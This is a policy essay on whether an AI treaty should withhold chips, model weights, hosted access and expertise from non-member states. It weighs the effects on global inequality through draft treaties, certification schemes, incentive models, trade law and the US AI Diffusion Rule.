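# Withholding Advanced AI from Countries Outside a Treaty, and the Effect on Global Inequality

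## What can be withheld from a country, and who holds it now

An international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) would commit states to common rules for building or using AI, such as limits on training dangerous systems or inspections of the data centres where training takes place. States that accept these obligations are parties to the treaty, and all others are non-parties. Several proposals add a non-party restriction, which would bar parties from supplying certain goods, services or knowledge to non-parties. This might persuade non-parties to join, but it might also widen the AI divide, the gap between countries in their ability to build, obtain and productively use AI.

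Either effect depends on what members can withhold. AI models are trained and run on specialised chips, which factories make and companies install by the thousand in data centres. Chips and data centres together are called compute. A developer uses compute to train a model, which produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable hardware. Most users instead reach the model over the internet while the supplier keeps the weights, which is called hosted access. The most capable general-purpose models at a given date are called frontier models, and only a handful of companies have trained any.

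### The layers of supply

The nearer to the user a supplier cuts, the sooner the user feels it.

Chip-making equipment can also be withheld. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints patterns on silicon with very short-wave light, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July by a body of scientists that the General Assembly created in 2025, lists ASML among the suppliers with 80% or more of the world market for their step in the supply chain. A government withholds the machines by refusing an export licence. Machines already delivered keep running, though they need parts and servicing from the maker. A refusal directly affects only the few countries with advanced chip factories, and the effect builds over years as those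 factories fall behind. Even if the government later grants the licence, which it can do in a day, those countries will have lost years of factory-building.

Chips are the next layer. The American company Nvidia designs most of them and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Each accounts for at least 80% of its step, by the UN panel's count. A finished chip also needs parts that few firms can make. *AI Chip Components*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI, tracks advanced silicon wafers, the packaging that joins chips to memory, and high-bandwidth memory. TSMC supplies the wafers and the packaging. A government with authority over any of these firms can refuse licences for finished chips or for the parts.

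Installed chips keep working after a country is cut off from new ones, so at first the country loses ground only relative to others. The gap grows quickly. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), world AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and now equals that of 17.1 million Nvidia H100s, a chip analysts use as a standard unit. At that rate, a country with 1% of the world's compute and no new supply would hold about 0.3% after one year and 0.09% after two. Even after shipments resume, the country still has to buy and install the chips it missed.

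Smuggling also weakens chip bans. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute China has. Domestic production helps China less. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the Chinese manufacturer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

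A country without chips can rent them from cloud companies, which let customers run their own software in distant data centres. The three largest companies have over 60% of the market. Renting matters to rich developers too, since most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*. A provider can cut off a customer by closing its account, either by its own choice or on a government's order. The customer's work stops the same day, and reopening the account is just as quick. A ban on shipping chips does not by itself prevent renting. Under current American controls, Chinese customers may generally use computing located outside China, subject to sanctions screening and restrictions on what they do with it, according to Epoch AI.

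Model weights differ from hardware because a copy costs almost nothing to make. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers withholds them by default. Other developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. The producer of such a model cannot revoke access, as the United Nations panel observes, and cannot monitor or stop misuse. So a country can be cut off only from models whose weights nobody has published yet. It can keep using the models it has downloaded if it has the chips to run them, but it falls behind as fast as newer models improve.

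Hosted access is the easiest thing to take away. A company can block one account or every account in a country within minutes, and can lift the block just as quickly. Governments would have to act through the three companies that have over 60% of the market for models that other firms' software calls over the internet. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that, under the most defensible reading of American export law, the company that develops and deploys a closed model counts as the exporter of any controlled technical information the model produces for a foreign user. Enforcement is imperfect because users can falsify their location and hide their identity.

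Companies already withhold hosted access without any treaty. In spring 2026, models such as Anthropic's Mythos began to find serious flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system with a reputation for security. The developers held these models back from general release and gave access to selected organisations.

Knowledge is the most scattered layer. It spreads through papers, university training and staff who change jobs. Universities and companies decide what to publish and whom to train or hire, while governments decide on visas. American export law does not restrict published information, but it can treat a conversation as an export. In Just Security's example, sharing controlled technology with a South African engineer inside the United States may need a licence because it can count as a "deemed export". Cutting off access to knowledge works slowly,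 over the years it takes to train a specialist, and it cannot remove what people have already learned. If a country later regains its student places, it will still lack the specialists who would have trained in the meantime.

Hosted models are a service, but they can also pass on know-how. The Law Reform Institute, an American research group, asked models from four leading US developers plain questions about weapons technology, without trying to get around safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably fall under American arms-export rules in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check that the information was accurate. Still, a state that blocks engineers and papers but leaves chatbots open may be letting out some of the know-how it means to withhold.

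### How compute, developers and users are spread

Two countries build most of the world's advanced AI, and one of them has most of the compute. The figures below measure different things.

| Measure | United States | China | Everyone else | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, by location, 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% | United Nations |
| AI compute by the country where it ended up, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | Epoch AI |
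| Notable AI models produced in 2025, by the developer's base | 59 | 35 | 13 | United Nations |

The cluster figure is the best guide to who could train a frontier model, since training takes many chips in one place, but it covers only clusters that researchers know about. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats such data for China as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. The second row, which Epoch AI published in October 2026, uses customs records and includes chips that China makes for itself. It comes closer to measuring who has obtained hardware, in clusters of any size. The two methods agree closely on the United States but less well on China, where secrecy and smuggling make any number doubtful.

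Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. When one of them runs a data centre in Asia or Africa, a count by location includes it in the host country's total, but the host may have little say over who uses it. Ownership is unlikely to even out soon. The biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute in 2026, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

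The model count measures developers' output, and "notable" is a looser standard than "frontier". Even so, only 13 of the 107 notable models came from outside the United States and China. Private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, so companies rather than governments make many of the decisions about who may have a model and on what terms.

AI use is far more widespread than AI development. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age people used AI in the first quarter of 2026, up from 16.3% the quarter before. The United Arab Emirates ranked first at 70.1%, while the United States, which has about three quarters of the compute, ranked 21st at 31.3%. The rate was 27.5% in the richer countries of the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South, and Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026*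 (2026) reports that this gap is still widening.

These percentages are estimates. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which scales up anonymous usage data from Microsoft's own products to account for device access and mobile use across 147 economies. The results correlate strongly with national income. Our World in Data warns in *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. The percentages also can't show whether use is productive, because a person who tried a chatbot once in the period counts the same as an engineer who works with one all day.

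No comparable figure exists for the middle gap, the ability to obtain AI. That ability depends on whether suppliers serve a country, what they charge, and what right they have to stop. The United Nations panel distinguishes access from adoption because access to a model creates no economic value until people and firms fit it into their work, and many places lack the electricity or skills to do so. The panel also holds that the divide involves more than access, since a country may have plenty of foreign AI but no practical control over its standards, safeguards or fit with local conditions.

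The three gaps determine what a country would lose if it were cut off. The large majority of countries have no frontier developer, so a ban on chip-making machines would have little noticeable effect on them, while a ban on hosted access would affect their users immediately.

### Three kinds of outsider

A treaty that withholds any of these things has to settle from whom, and states can end up outside for quite different reasons.

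Some governments would refuse to join, perhaps because they see the rules as a threat to their security or industry. They would not be violating the treaty, since they never accepted its obligations. A non-party restriction binds the members, who have agreed among themselves not to supply countries outside the treaty.

A party that breaks the treaty's rules, for example by hiding a large data centre it had promised to declare, is in a different legal position. This is non-compliance, and the treaty can provide for consequences that the state agreed to when it joined, including loss of supply.

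Other states would be willing to comply but lack the means. Compliance requires inspectors, a regulator, and engineers who can work out what a data centre is being used for. The United Nations panel found that most governments lack the technical staff to follow rapid changes in the technology, even in advanced economies. It also cites figures from the UN's trade and development body showing that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance, and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. A government in this position might stay out of the treaty because it could not meet the obligations, or it might join and then fail to meet them.

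A rule that withholds AI from all non-members treats states too poor to join the same as states that refused. Basing access only on compliance instead would penalize poor members that can't meet their obligations along with members that cheat. Telling these cases apart requires evidence of each state's means and motives, which may be hard to get because a missing inspection report looks the same whether the government had something to hide or had no inspectors.

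### What the law contains today

No AI treaty in force restricts what its parties can supply to non-parties. The closest thing to a general AI treaty is a framework convention on AI from the Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. The convention opened for signature in September 2024 and requires its parties to keep their AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. No article obliges them to withhold chips, models or know-how from anyone.

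Article 25 of the convention encourages parties to help non-parties act consistently with it and join it, and to include them in exchanges of information. The convention's only exclusion is in Article 23, which lets the Conference of the Parties, the body in which members' representatives consult, restrict the participation of a party that has lost its membership of the Council of Europe over a serious violation of the organisation's statute. That restriction would not affect the party's supply of AI.

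The convention would be poorly suited to imposing a restriction. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence or most research on systems not yet available for use. That last exemption covers much of the work of training a frontier model.

The convention is not in force either. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union in May. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* explains that the treaty takes effect at least three months after five signatories ratify it, including three members of the Council of Europe. The European Union is not a member of the Council, so the treaty still needs all three of those ratifications and cannot take effect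 before February 2027.

Most other multilateral work on AI is soft law, meaning declarations and principles that bind nobody. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that only a few states take part actively and continuously. For now, withholding therefore depends on company decisions and on national export controls, which require permission to supply listed technology abroad. Voluntary coalitions around the United States and China are recruiting members, but they are not treaties, and the non-party restriction exists only in drafts.

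## The case for making AI access a benefit of treaty membership

A state that limits AI development for safety gives up business and has to admit inspectors. If the limits work, every country is safer, including those that accepted no limits, so each government is tempted to leave the burden to others. Economists call this free-riding. Supporters of conditional access would counter it by reserving other benefits for members, such as access to chips, models or a market for AI products. A state that stayed out would still be safer, but it would lose those benefits.

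People who make this argument hope that few countries will ever go without advanced AI. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of very capable AI, argues that the best way to deal with countries outside the treaty is to get them to join. The team would offer members computing power and help with costs, and would put countries that stay outside at a disadvantage.

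### Certification backed by trade rules

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards for overseeing advanced civilian AI and certify jurisdictions that met them. Each government would write the standards into law and have a regulator enforce them against its companies, for example by licensing large training runs. The organization would then judge the government's system as a whole. This structure comes from international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering. The proposal leaves out military and intelligence systems, where Trager, Harack and colleagues expect agreement to come more slowly.

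A certificate is valuable because certified states would prohibit imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from an uncertified jurisdiction. They could also stop exporting AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to those jurisdictions. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) describes a basic and a strong form of enforcement. In the basic form, each certified country decides for itself whether to restrict trade. In the strong form, a country must put the restrictions into domestic law before it can get a certificate.

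Enforcing sanctions is costly, and each government would rather leave the job to others. The strong form addresses this old weakness because a government that stopped enforcing the restrictions would lose its own certificate and its free trade in AI with the rest. Governments could drop the restrictions only by agreeing to do so together.

The import ban and the chip export ban would hurt different countries. Read literally, the import ban depends on where the AI comes from. If the United States were certified, a clothing exporter in an uncertified country could plan its production with an American model and keep selling abroad, while an AI company in the same country would lose its foreign customers. The chip export ban would affect every uncertified country that wanted a data centre.

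Trager and colleagues expect developing states to be able to join cheaply, especially if the organisation offers to monitor companies for governments that lack the staff. They would also have the organisation, or a separate body, spread safe AI technology. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players could start the scheme without a treaty and rely on the trade rules to bring in the rest.

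### Chips for parties only

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues of the MIRI team, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with much stricter limits. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which the paper defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and a technical body would run the inspections.

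Article IV bans training runs of more than 10^24 computing operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval. To make these limits enforceable, Article V gives parties 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

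The treatment of outsiders follows from this monitoring. Under Article I, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Article VI and its notes set the terms of supply.

| What a party might supply | To another party | To a non-party |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Approval presumed, with tracking | Refusal presumed |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Only if the Executive Council agrees unanimously | Refusal presumed |
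| Other advanced chips, and equipment for making them | No restriction under this article | Only with the technical body's authorisation and tracking |
| Remote use of chips and models | Allowed within the treaty's limits | Allowed within the same limits, with a ban as a further option |

Chip-making equipment gets the strictest treatment because the drafters worry that a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave. Any AI chips it already had would be useful for only a few years, but its factories could keep producing new ones for many years.

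"Advanced" chips include anything made with 28-nanometre technology or finer, which covers the main processors in modern phones and laptops. A non-party would therefore need the technical body's permission for supplies that have little to do with AI. The article does not specify whether a chip inside a finished phone counts.

Non-parties could still rent computing power inside party states, because inspectors would already be monitoring those chips. Parties could go further and ban non-parties from renting chips or using AI models over the internet.

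A state that joins the treaty can own AI chips and run existing models on them under supervision, but it does not gain knowledge of how to build stronger models. Article VIII forbids parties to teach, publish or fund prohibited research, and it makes no exception for other members.

Taiwan does not fit this scheme easily. It makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status could keep it from becoming a party, and Article I would then deny it the chips it produces. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the approach used for Taiwan under the nuclear treaty. Taiwan has not joined that treaty but says it is bound by its principles, and international inspectors check its nuclear sites under a separate agreement. A similar arrangement for AI would give a non-party access because of how it behaves, and the same reasoning could apply to other non-parties.

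### A treaty without an exclusion clause

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews recent proposals and recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The treaty would apply to models above a compute threshold. Government AI safety institutes would examine these models during development, and accredited auditors would check the developers' security and management. If the institutes found a model unacceptably risky, the state responsible would have to make sure that work on it paused. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing those customers used.

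The paper describes trade and benefit-sharing as the most promising incentives for joining, but its list of provisions includes neither, and global inequality is outside its scope. The list also has no rule about supplying non-parties, so a party could sell them any number of chips, and a developer could move to a non-party country to escape the audits. Supporters of non-party restrictions want to close that gap, which matters most where a non-party has enough electricity and money to host a large data centre.

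### Breach and withdrawal

Under the certification scheme, a government loses its certificate, and the trade that depends on it, if its rules are too lax or it fails to enforce them. A government that leaves voluntarily also loses both, and faces no further penalty.

A country need not lose access suddenly. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the money-laundering body on which Trager and colleagues partly based their design, agrees an action plan with a country whose controls are weak and then follows its progress. Bulgaria committed to reforms in October 2023, and in June 2026 the FATF judged its plan substantially complete and decided an on-site assessment should follow. A similar procedure for AI would suit a government that was willing to comply but short of staff, though it would be far too slow for one hiding a dangerous training run.

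Under Article XI of MIRI's draft treaty, a party that suspects another of cheating notifies it, and the accused state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the Executive Council can investigate. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions" under Article XII, which range from cyber-sabotage to military strikes on data centres. Protective actions are a last resort that can be used against parties and non-parties, and they require credible evidence that a state is pursuing superintelligence in violation of the treaty's limits.

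A party may withdraw from MIRI's treaty on 12 months' notice. During that year it must hand over or permanently disable its monitored chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, and it can still face protective actions afterwards. The drafters acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they found in earlier treaties. *Article XV*, a parallel text on the website of the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would put a single international agency in charge of removing the hardware. Under MIRI's treaty, members of the Executive Council share that role, so a departing state might have to surrender its chips to the United States or China.

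This makes joining riskier for a small state. Suppose a state with a modest data centre joins and later objects to an amendment, which the Executive Council can adopt by consensus without the consent of the other parties. If the state leaves, it loses the chips it bought before joining as well as any it acquired afterwards.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would pause a dangerous model, but its listed provisions include no penalty for a state that refuses to enforce the pause and no terms for withdrawal. General treaty law would apply unless negotiators added these terms.

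### Reward and security as reasons for withholding

The MIRI draft withholds chips from countries outside the treaty, partly to reward states that join and partly to keep dangerous capabilities out of places nobody monitors. It uses one rule for both, but the two purposes call for different policies.

To reward joining, members should withhold whatever countries outside the treaty value most, whether or not it is dangerous, and supply it once those countries join. If the purpose is security, members should withhold only what could help build or misuse a dangerous system, even if withholding harmless services might persuade a government to sign. They should also apply the same caution to members they do not trust. Article VI already takes this approach to chip-making equipment, which can be refused even to a party.

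A poor state with no AI developers, few engineers and an unreliable electricity supply could not build a superintelligent system, or even a frontier model. MIRI's figures suggest that a small purchase of chips would bring little risk. Sixteen H100s would need about two years of steady use to reach the banned 10^24 operations. The draft lets parties keep clusters of that size without monitoring, and such a cluster would be no more dangerous at a university in a non-party state than at one in a party state.

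The MIRI Technical Governance Team has reasons for including even harmless non-parties in the restrictions. Monitoring them still costs money. A party might secretly move research there, or researchers who dislike the rules might emigrate. A foreign company could also build a large data centre in a country that has no use for one. These are good reasons to refuse large numbers of chips to any place that inspectors cannot enter, but they support requiring inspection more directly than requiring membership. Letting inspectors into a poor state's only data centre would remove most of the danger, even if the state never signed the treaty.

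The security reason is weaker still for hosted access, which the supplier can monitor and cut off. MIRI's draft lets non-parties keep this access by default, and its notes include a ban only as an option if parties need more pressure. However, the drafters judged in August 2025 that existing models could do little to advance superintelligence research. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, so access to the strongest models may need more control than the drafters assumed. A clinic or tax office using an ordinary model would still pose no such threat, so cutting it off could only serve to pressure its government.

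### When joining pays

Whether this pressure works depends on what each state stands to gain. Let V be the value of the AI access a state receives as a member, C the burden of complying with the treaty, and V_out the value of the AI it can get without joining. A government that cares only about these three quantities joins if V − C is greater than V_out. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this condition, and their units are arbitrary.

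| State | V | C | V − C | V_out | Joins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small state with few alternatives | 10 | 2 | 8 | 1 | Yes |
| Large rival with its own AI industry | 10 | 2 | 8 | 9 | No |
| Willing state that cannot afford compliance | 10 | 12 | −2 | 1 | No |

The rival stays out because it can make most of what the members would deny it. Members could offer it more, but they would have to raise V above 11. They could also try to push V_out below 8 by cutting off equipment and parts. Open-weight models would raise V_out for any state with chips to run them.

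For the willing state, the burden of compliance exceeds the value of membership, so joining is worth −2. Withholding AI cannot bring it in, because even if members cut V_out from 1 to 0, it would still do better by staying out. Members would have to lower the value of staying out below −2, for example with tariffs or sanctions on its other trade, or offer it aid worth more than 3 for joining. Aid of exactly 3 would only match the 1 it already has outside.

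The condition leaves out the treaty's effect on safety. This hardly matters for a small state, because its decision barely changes the danger and it gets the same protection either way. But if a large rival's refusal would restart a dangerous race, joining brings it a benefit that it cannot get from outside. If that benefit is worth 3, joining is worth 10 − 2 + 3 = 11, which is more than 9. Scher and colleagues rely mainly on this argument for the great powers. They expect the United States and China to halt development if their leaders come to believe that superintelligence could kill everyone, not in exchange for chips. The smaller states would then follow, mostly because of the two powers' influence and control over supply.

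Compliance also burdens some states more than others. A country without frontier developers would lose almost nothing from a ban on frontier training, so its burden would consist mainly of inspectors, record-keeping and legal work. The leading states would give up far more. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would surrender America's technological lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

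### What economists found about sanctions and clubs

The economist Scott Barrett modelled a similar choice in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (1997). In his model, a treaty supplies a global public good, such as a protected ozone layer, and its members can refuse to trade with outsiders. While the treaty has few members, a trade ban hurts them badly because most of their customers are outside, and other states have little reason to join. Once enough states have joined, outsiders lose more from the ban than they save by free-riding, so they all want to join. The same rules can therefore produce a treaty with few members or one that every state joins.

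Barrett's remedy is a minimum participation clause, under which the obligations and the trade ban take effect only when enough states have ratified. No government then risks being one of a few that have cut off trade with the rest of the world. The threat of a trade ban must also be credible, so members must prefer carrying it out to backing down, although they won't have to carry it out if every state joins. His leading example was the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricts trade with non-parties.

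For an AI treaty, which countries joined would matter more than how many. A treaty with 100 members could withhold very little if none of them were main chip suppliers. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could together withhold the best hardware from almost everyone, and if China also joined, there would be no large alternative supplier. A minimum participation clause would therefore have to name particular suppliers or require members to account for a set share of world chip production.

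In *Climate Clubs*, William Nordhaus (2015) modeled a milder penalty. Members of his club agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He simulated 15 regions of the world at carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no coalition that cut emissions much was stable. At prices of $12.50 and $25, a tariff of about 2% was enough to bring in every region. At $50, the club needed a tariff of about 5% to be almost fully effective, and at $100 even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region.

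In the terms used above, the tariff lowers V_out and the carbon price raises C. A small penalty can keep countries in a treaty with light obligations, but heavier obligations require a larger penalty. MIRI's draft places heavy obligations on the countries with frontier developers, which are also the hardest to penalise.

Nordhaus's result only partly applies to AI. A tariff brings in revenue, so members have some reason to keep charging it, whereas a chip ban costs their companies sales. Refusing a poor country would cost Nvidia very little, while refusing a rich one could cost it billions, so the threat is most credible against the countries that matter least to safety. An outsider facing a tariff can still trade at a slightly worse price, but a full ban on chips and models could leave it with almost no access to advanced AI, a far larger loss than is needed to make it join.

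### Benefit-sharing as a reply to the charge of unfairness

The strongest objection to making access conditional on membership is that it is unfair to the willing state in the example. Supporters reply that the treaty should come with help. The MIRI Technical Governance Team concedes that monitoring costs small countries the most relative to the size of their economies. It wants wealthier parties to share costs and give technical assistance, and expects the founding powers to pay for most of the early monitoring, when it is most expensive.

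Help can make joining worthwhile by lowering the costs of membership or raising its benefits. If an international body monitored companies for the willing state, as Trager and colleagues suggest, and this cut the state's costs from 12 to 8, membership would be worth a net 2 and the state would join. Extra computing power worth 4 would have the same effect by raising V from 10 to 14. The monitoring service would probably be better to start with, because a government without engineers may be unable to use more computing power.

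*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Claire Dennis and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three things that richer states and companies could share: resources for building AI, such as computing power and data; wider access to finished AI systems; and part of the money that AI earns. The report also distinguishes between motives for sharing, which include economic development, greater technological independence for the recipients, and diplomatic aims such as cooperation on AI governance.

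Some of these options fit an exclusion treaty better than others. Chips and data would do most to help a country build its own systems, but chips are also what governments concerned about security would most want to supervise. A shared data centre open to inspectors would be a compromise. Hosted access is quick to provide and easier to reconcile with security. A supplier could also adapt it to local languages or lower the price, but the recipient would depend on the supplier's continued goodwill. Money is the most flexible option because it could pay for regulators, electricity or schools, but it might not buy AI if suppliers could still refuse to sell.

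Sharing could also benefit the countries that pay for it. Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion by Dennis and colleagues that leading AI states may like benefit-sharing as a way to increase their share of the world market. A company that supplies free access today may gain paying customers later. This commercial motive makes the offer more credible than charity alone, but suppliers may then prefer countries with promising markets to those that most need help.

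Help works as an incentive only if it depends on joining. Suppose rich states gave every country, member or not, AI access worth 3 more than it had before. The willing state would get 13 − 12 = 1 inside the treaty and 4 outside, so it would still stay out, though the help might do it a lot of good. Making the help conditional on membership could change that decision, but it would leave a country with nothing if its parliament delayed ratification or the aid fell short.

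The draft treaties promise poor countries less help than this argument needs. None of the 15 articles in MIRI's text requires rich members to fund poor members' regulators or give them computing power. The preamble mentions preserving access to the benefits of AI, and Article III has members of the Executive Council fund the coalition's regular budget, so poor members would not have to pay a subscription. The nuclear treaty that served as a model goes further, with an article on cooperation in peaceful uses. Trager and colleagues assign benefit-sharing to their proposed organisation or a separate one, while the listed provisions of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty do not cover it. Until negotiators specify amounts and deadlines, a poor country would know that staying out meant exclusion, but could not be sure what help it would get by joining.

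### The legal basis for withholding

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations for a country outside it without that country's consent. Members may still agree to withhold advanced AI from non-members if their other agreements allow it, because such a restriction binds only the members.

The protective actions in MIRI's draft treaty have a much weaker legal basis. Only parties would have agreed not to treat them as aggression. The United Nations Charter prohibits the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. The draft relies on a right to self-defence before an attack occurs, which many states reject.

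The Vienna Convention allows parties to suspend a treaty when another party commits a material breach, which means an unjustified rejection of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. The other parties can suspend the treaty towards the offender by unanimous agreement, and a state especially affected by the breach can suspend it in its own dealings with the offender. The definition makes no exception for a state that lacked the means to comply. A treaty can set its own procedure instead, and to protect poor members it could require a period of help before they lose access to AI.

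If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a party can leave only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give at least 12 months' notice. This rule would apply to the Conditional AI Safety Treaty if negotiators did not add a withdrawal clause.

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules are the main obstacle to withholding AI from countries outside the treaty. A WTO member that gives one country a trade advantage must generally give it to all other WTO members, and most outright bans on importing or exporting goods are unlawful. Separate rules limit discrimination in services, which could include access to hosted AI. Both sets of rules have a security exception that covers, among other things, supplies for military use and measures a state considers necessary for its essential security in a war or other emergency in international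 relations. In 2019, a WTO panel ruled in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that judges can review whether such an emergency exists, although it left governments wide discretion over how to respond.

A ban on sending large chip clusters to a hostile and secretive state could plausibly fall under this exception. Denying a poor country's schools a language model to get its government to sign a treaty would be much harder to defend as a security measure.

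The certification scheme has a close precedent in a US ban on shrimp from countries that the United States had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim under an exception for conserving natural resources, but found the ban discriminatory because the United States had insisted on essentially its own methods and had given some Caribbean and Latin American countries more time and technical help than Asian exporters. After the United States made the rules more flexible and offered help more widely, the ban survived a second challenge in 2001. An AI scheme would have to rely on a different exception, but it could fail for the same reason if certified states helped their allies to qualify and cut off poorer countries they had not helped.

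## The case for supplying allies and refusing rivals

A government that controls AI supplies can choose its customers without a treaty. It can supply the states it trusts, refuse its rivals and bargain with the rest. The United States has rationed chips this way since 2022, and in June 2026 it restricted foreign access to two named models. Because this kind of access depends on a state's relations with the supplier, the supplier could still refuse a state that accepted all the safety rules that would earn it access under the draft treaties.

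### Security, a lead and bargaining power

The security argument is that a hostile state's intelligence service could use a model like Mythos to exploit a software flaw before anyone repaired it. If the people who maintain operating systems and power grids get the model a few months earlier, they can fix the worst flaws first. A treaty open to every state would remove that head start, because a hostile government could sign it to get the models.

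Model weights need even more protection, because nobody can recover a stolen copy. Supporters want the weights of the most capable models kept in data centres that can withstand espionage, in countries whose governments would not seize the facilities.

The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes how chips reach rivals through third countries. Washington restricted chip exports to countries in Central Asia and the Middle East in 2023, partly because it feared that chips sold there would end up in China. Smuggling then sprang up in Southeast Asia, and controls there would probably move it again, perhaps to India or Latin America. Supporters therefore want some control over exports to third countries, even if the supplier has no dispute with them.

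Some supporters also want the democracies to stay ahead. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the supply chain, build quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from adversaries. The coalition would use its advantage as a military deterrent and share the benefits of AI with countries that backed it. Amodei expected the coalition to grow until even the adversaries would do better to accept the same terms. On this view, a poor country's exclusion would be temporary, and the country could end it by siding with the coalition.

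A lead could make AI safer too. A developer six months ahead of its nearest rival can spend two of those months on testing and still be first, while a developer one week ahead will be tempted to skip the tests. A lead only helps if the developer uses the time for testing, which export controls on its rivals do not require.

Scarce chips also give the seller something to bargain with. Carnegie wanted Washington to press the Gulf states, in exchange for American hardware, to stop investing in China's AI and chip industries, and suggested asking India to crack down on smuggling. A supplier that sold freely to everyone would lose this leverage, as would one obliged by a universal treaty to supply members whatever else they did.

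Supplying allies with advanced AI is partly in America's own interest. American companies need more electricity than they can get quickly at home, and Australia, Canada and Norway can provide it on a large scale. Japan and the Netherlands make equipment that Chinese chip factories want, and they could stop cooperating with American controls if Washington denied them advanced AI too. Trying to keep a complete American monopoly might therefore help China make better chips.

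Carnegie sums up the aims as control, promotion and leverage, and they conflict. Control means shipping few chips, promotion means shipping many, and leverage means holding them back until the buyer agrees to conditions.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to balance all three aims in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it published in January 2025, days before leaving office. The rule sorted countries into three groups and would have taken effect on 15 May.

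| Group | Who was in it | Advanced chips | Weights of the most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan | Almost no restrictions | Allowed for companies based there, under security standards |
| Middle group | Most of the world, including India, Brazil and Nigeria | Allowed up to caps, with licences for larger orders | Only for companies based in the United States or a close ally |
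| Arms-embargoed countries | China, Russia and about 20 others | Existing ban continued | Banned |

A company in the middle group could import the equivalent of about 1,700 H100 chips a year without a licence. Larger orders counted against a national allowance equivalent to 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027, which would double if the country's government signed an agreement with Washington.

Small orders did not count towards the allowance, so thirty shell companies could have imported 51,000 chips in a year without applying for a licence. Carnegie suggested cutting the licence-free amount to about 300 chips.

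Cloud companies that met strict security standards could have exceeded the national allowance, within other limits. An American company with a million chips would have had to keep more than half of them in the United States. It could have put at most 250,000 across the middle group of countries and 70,000 in any one of them. It still could not have built the largest data centres in those countries.

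The weight controls applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a hundred times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. Open-weight models were exempt. A company based in Brazil could rent a frontier model over the internet and run any open model, but it could not hold a copy of the best closed model, even if the developer wanted to sell one.

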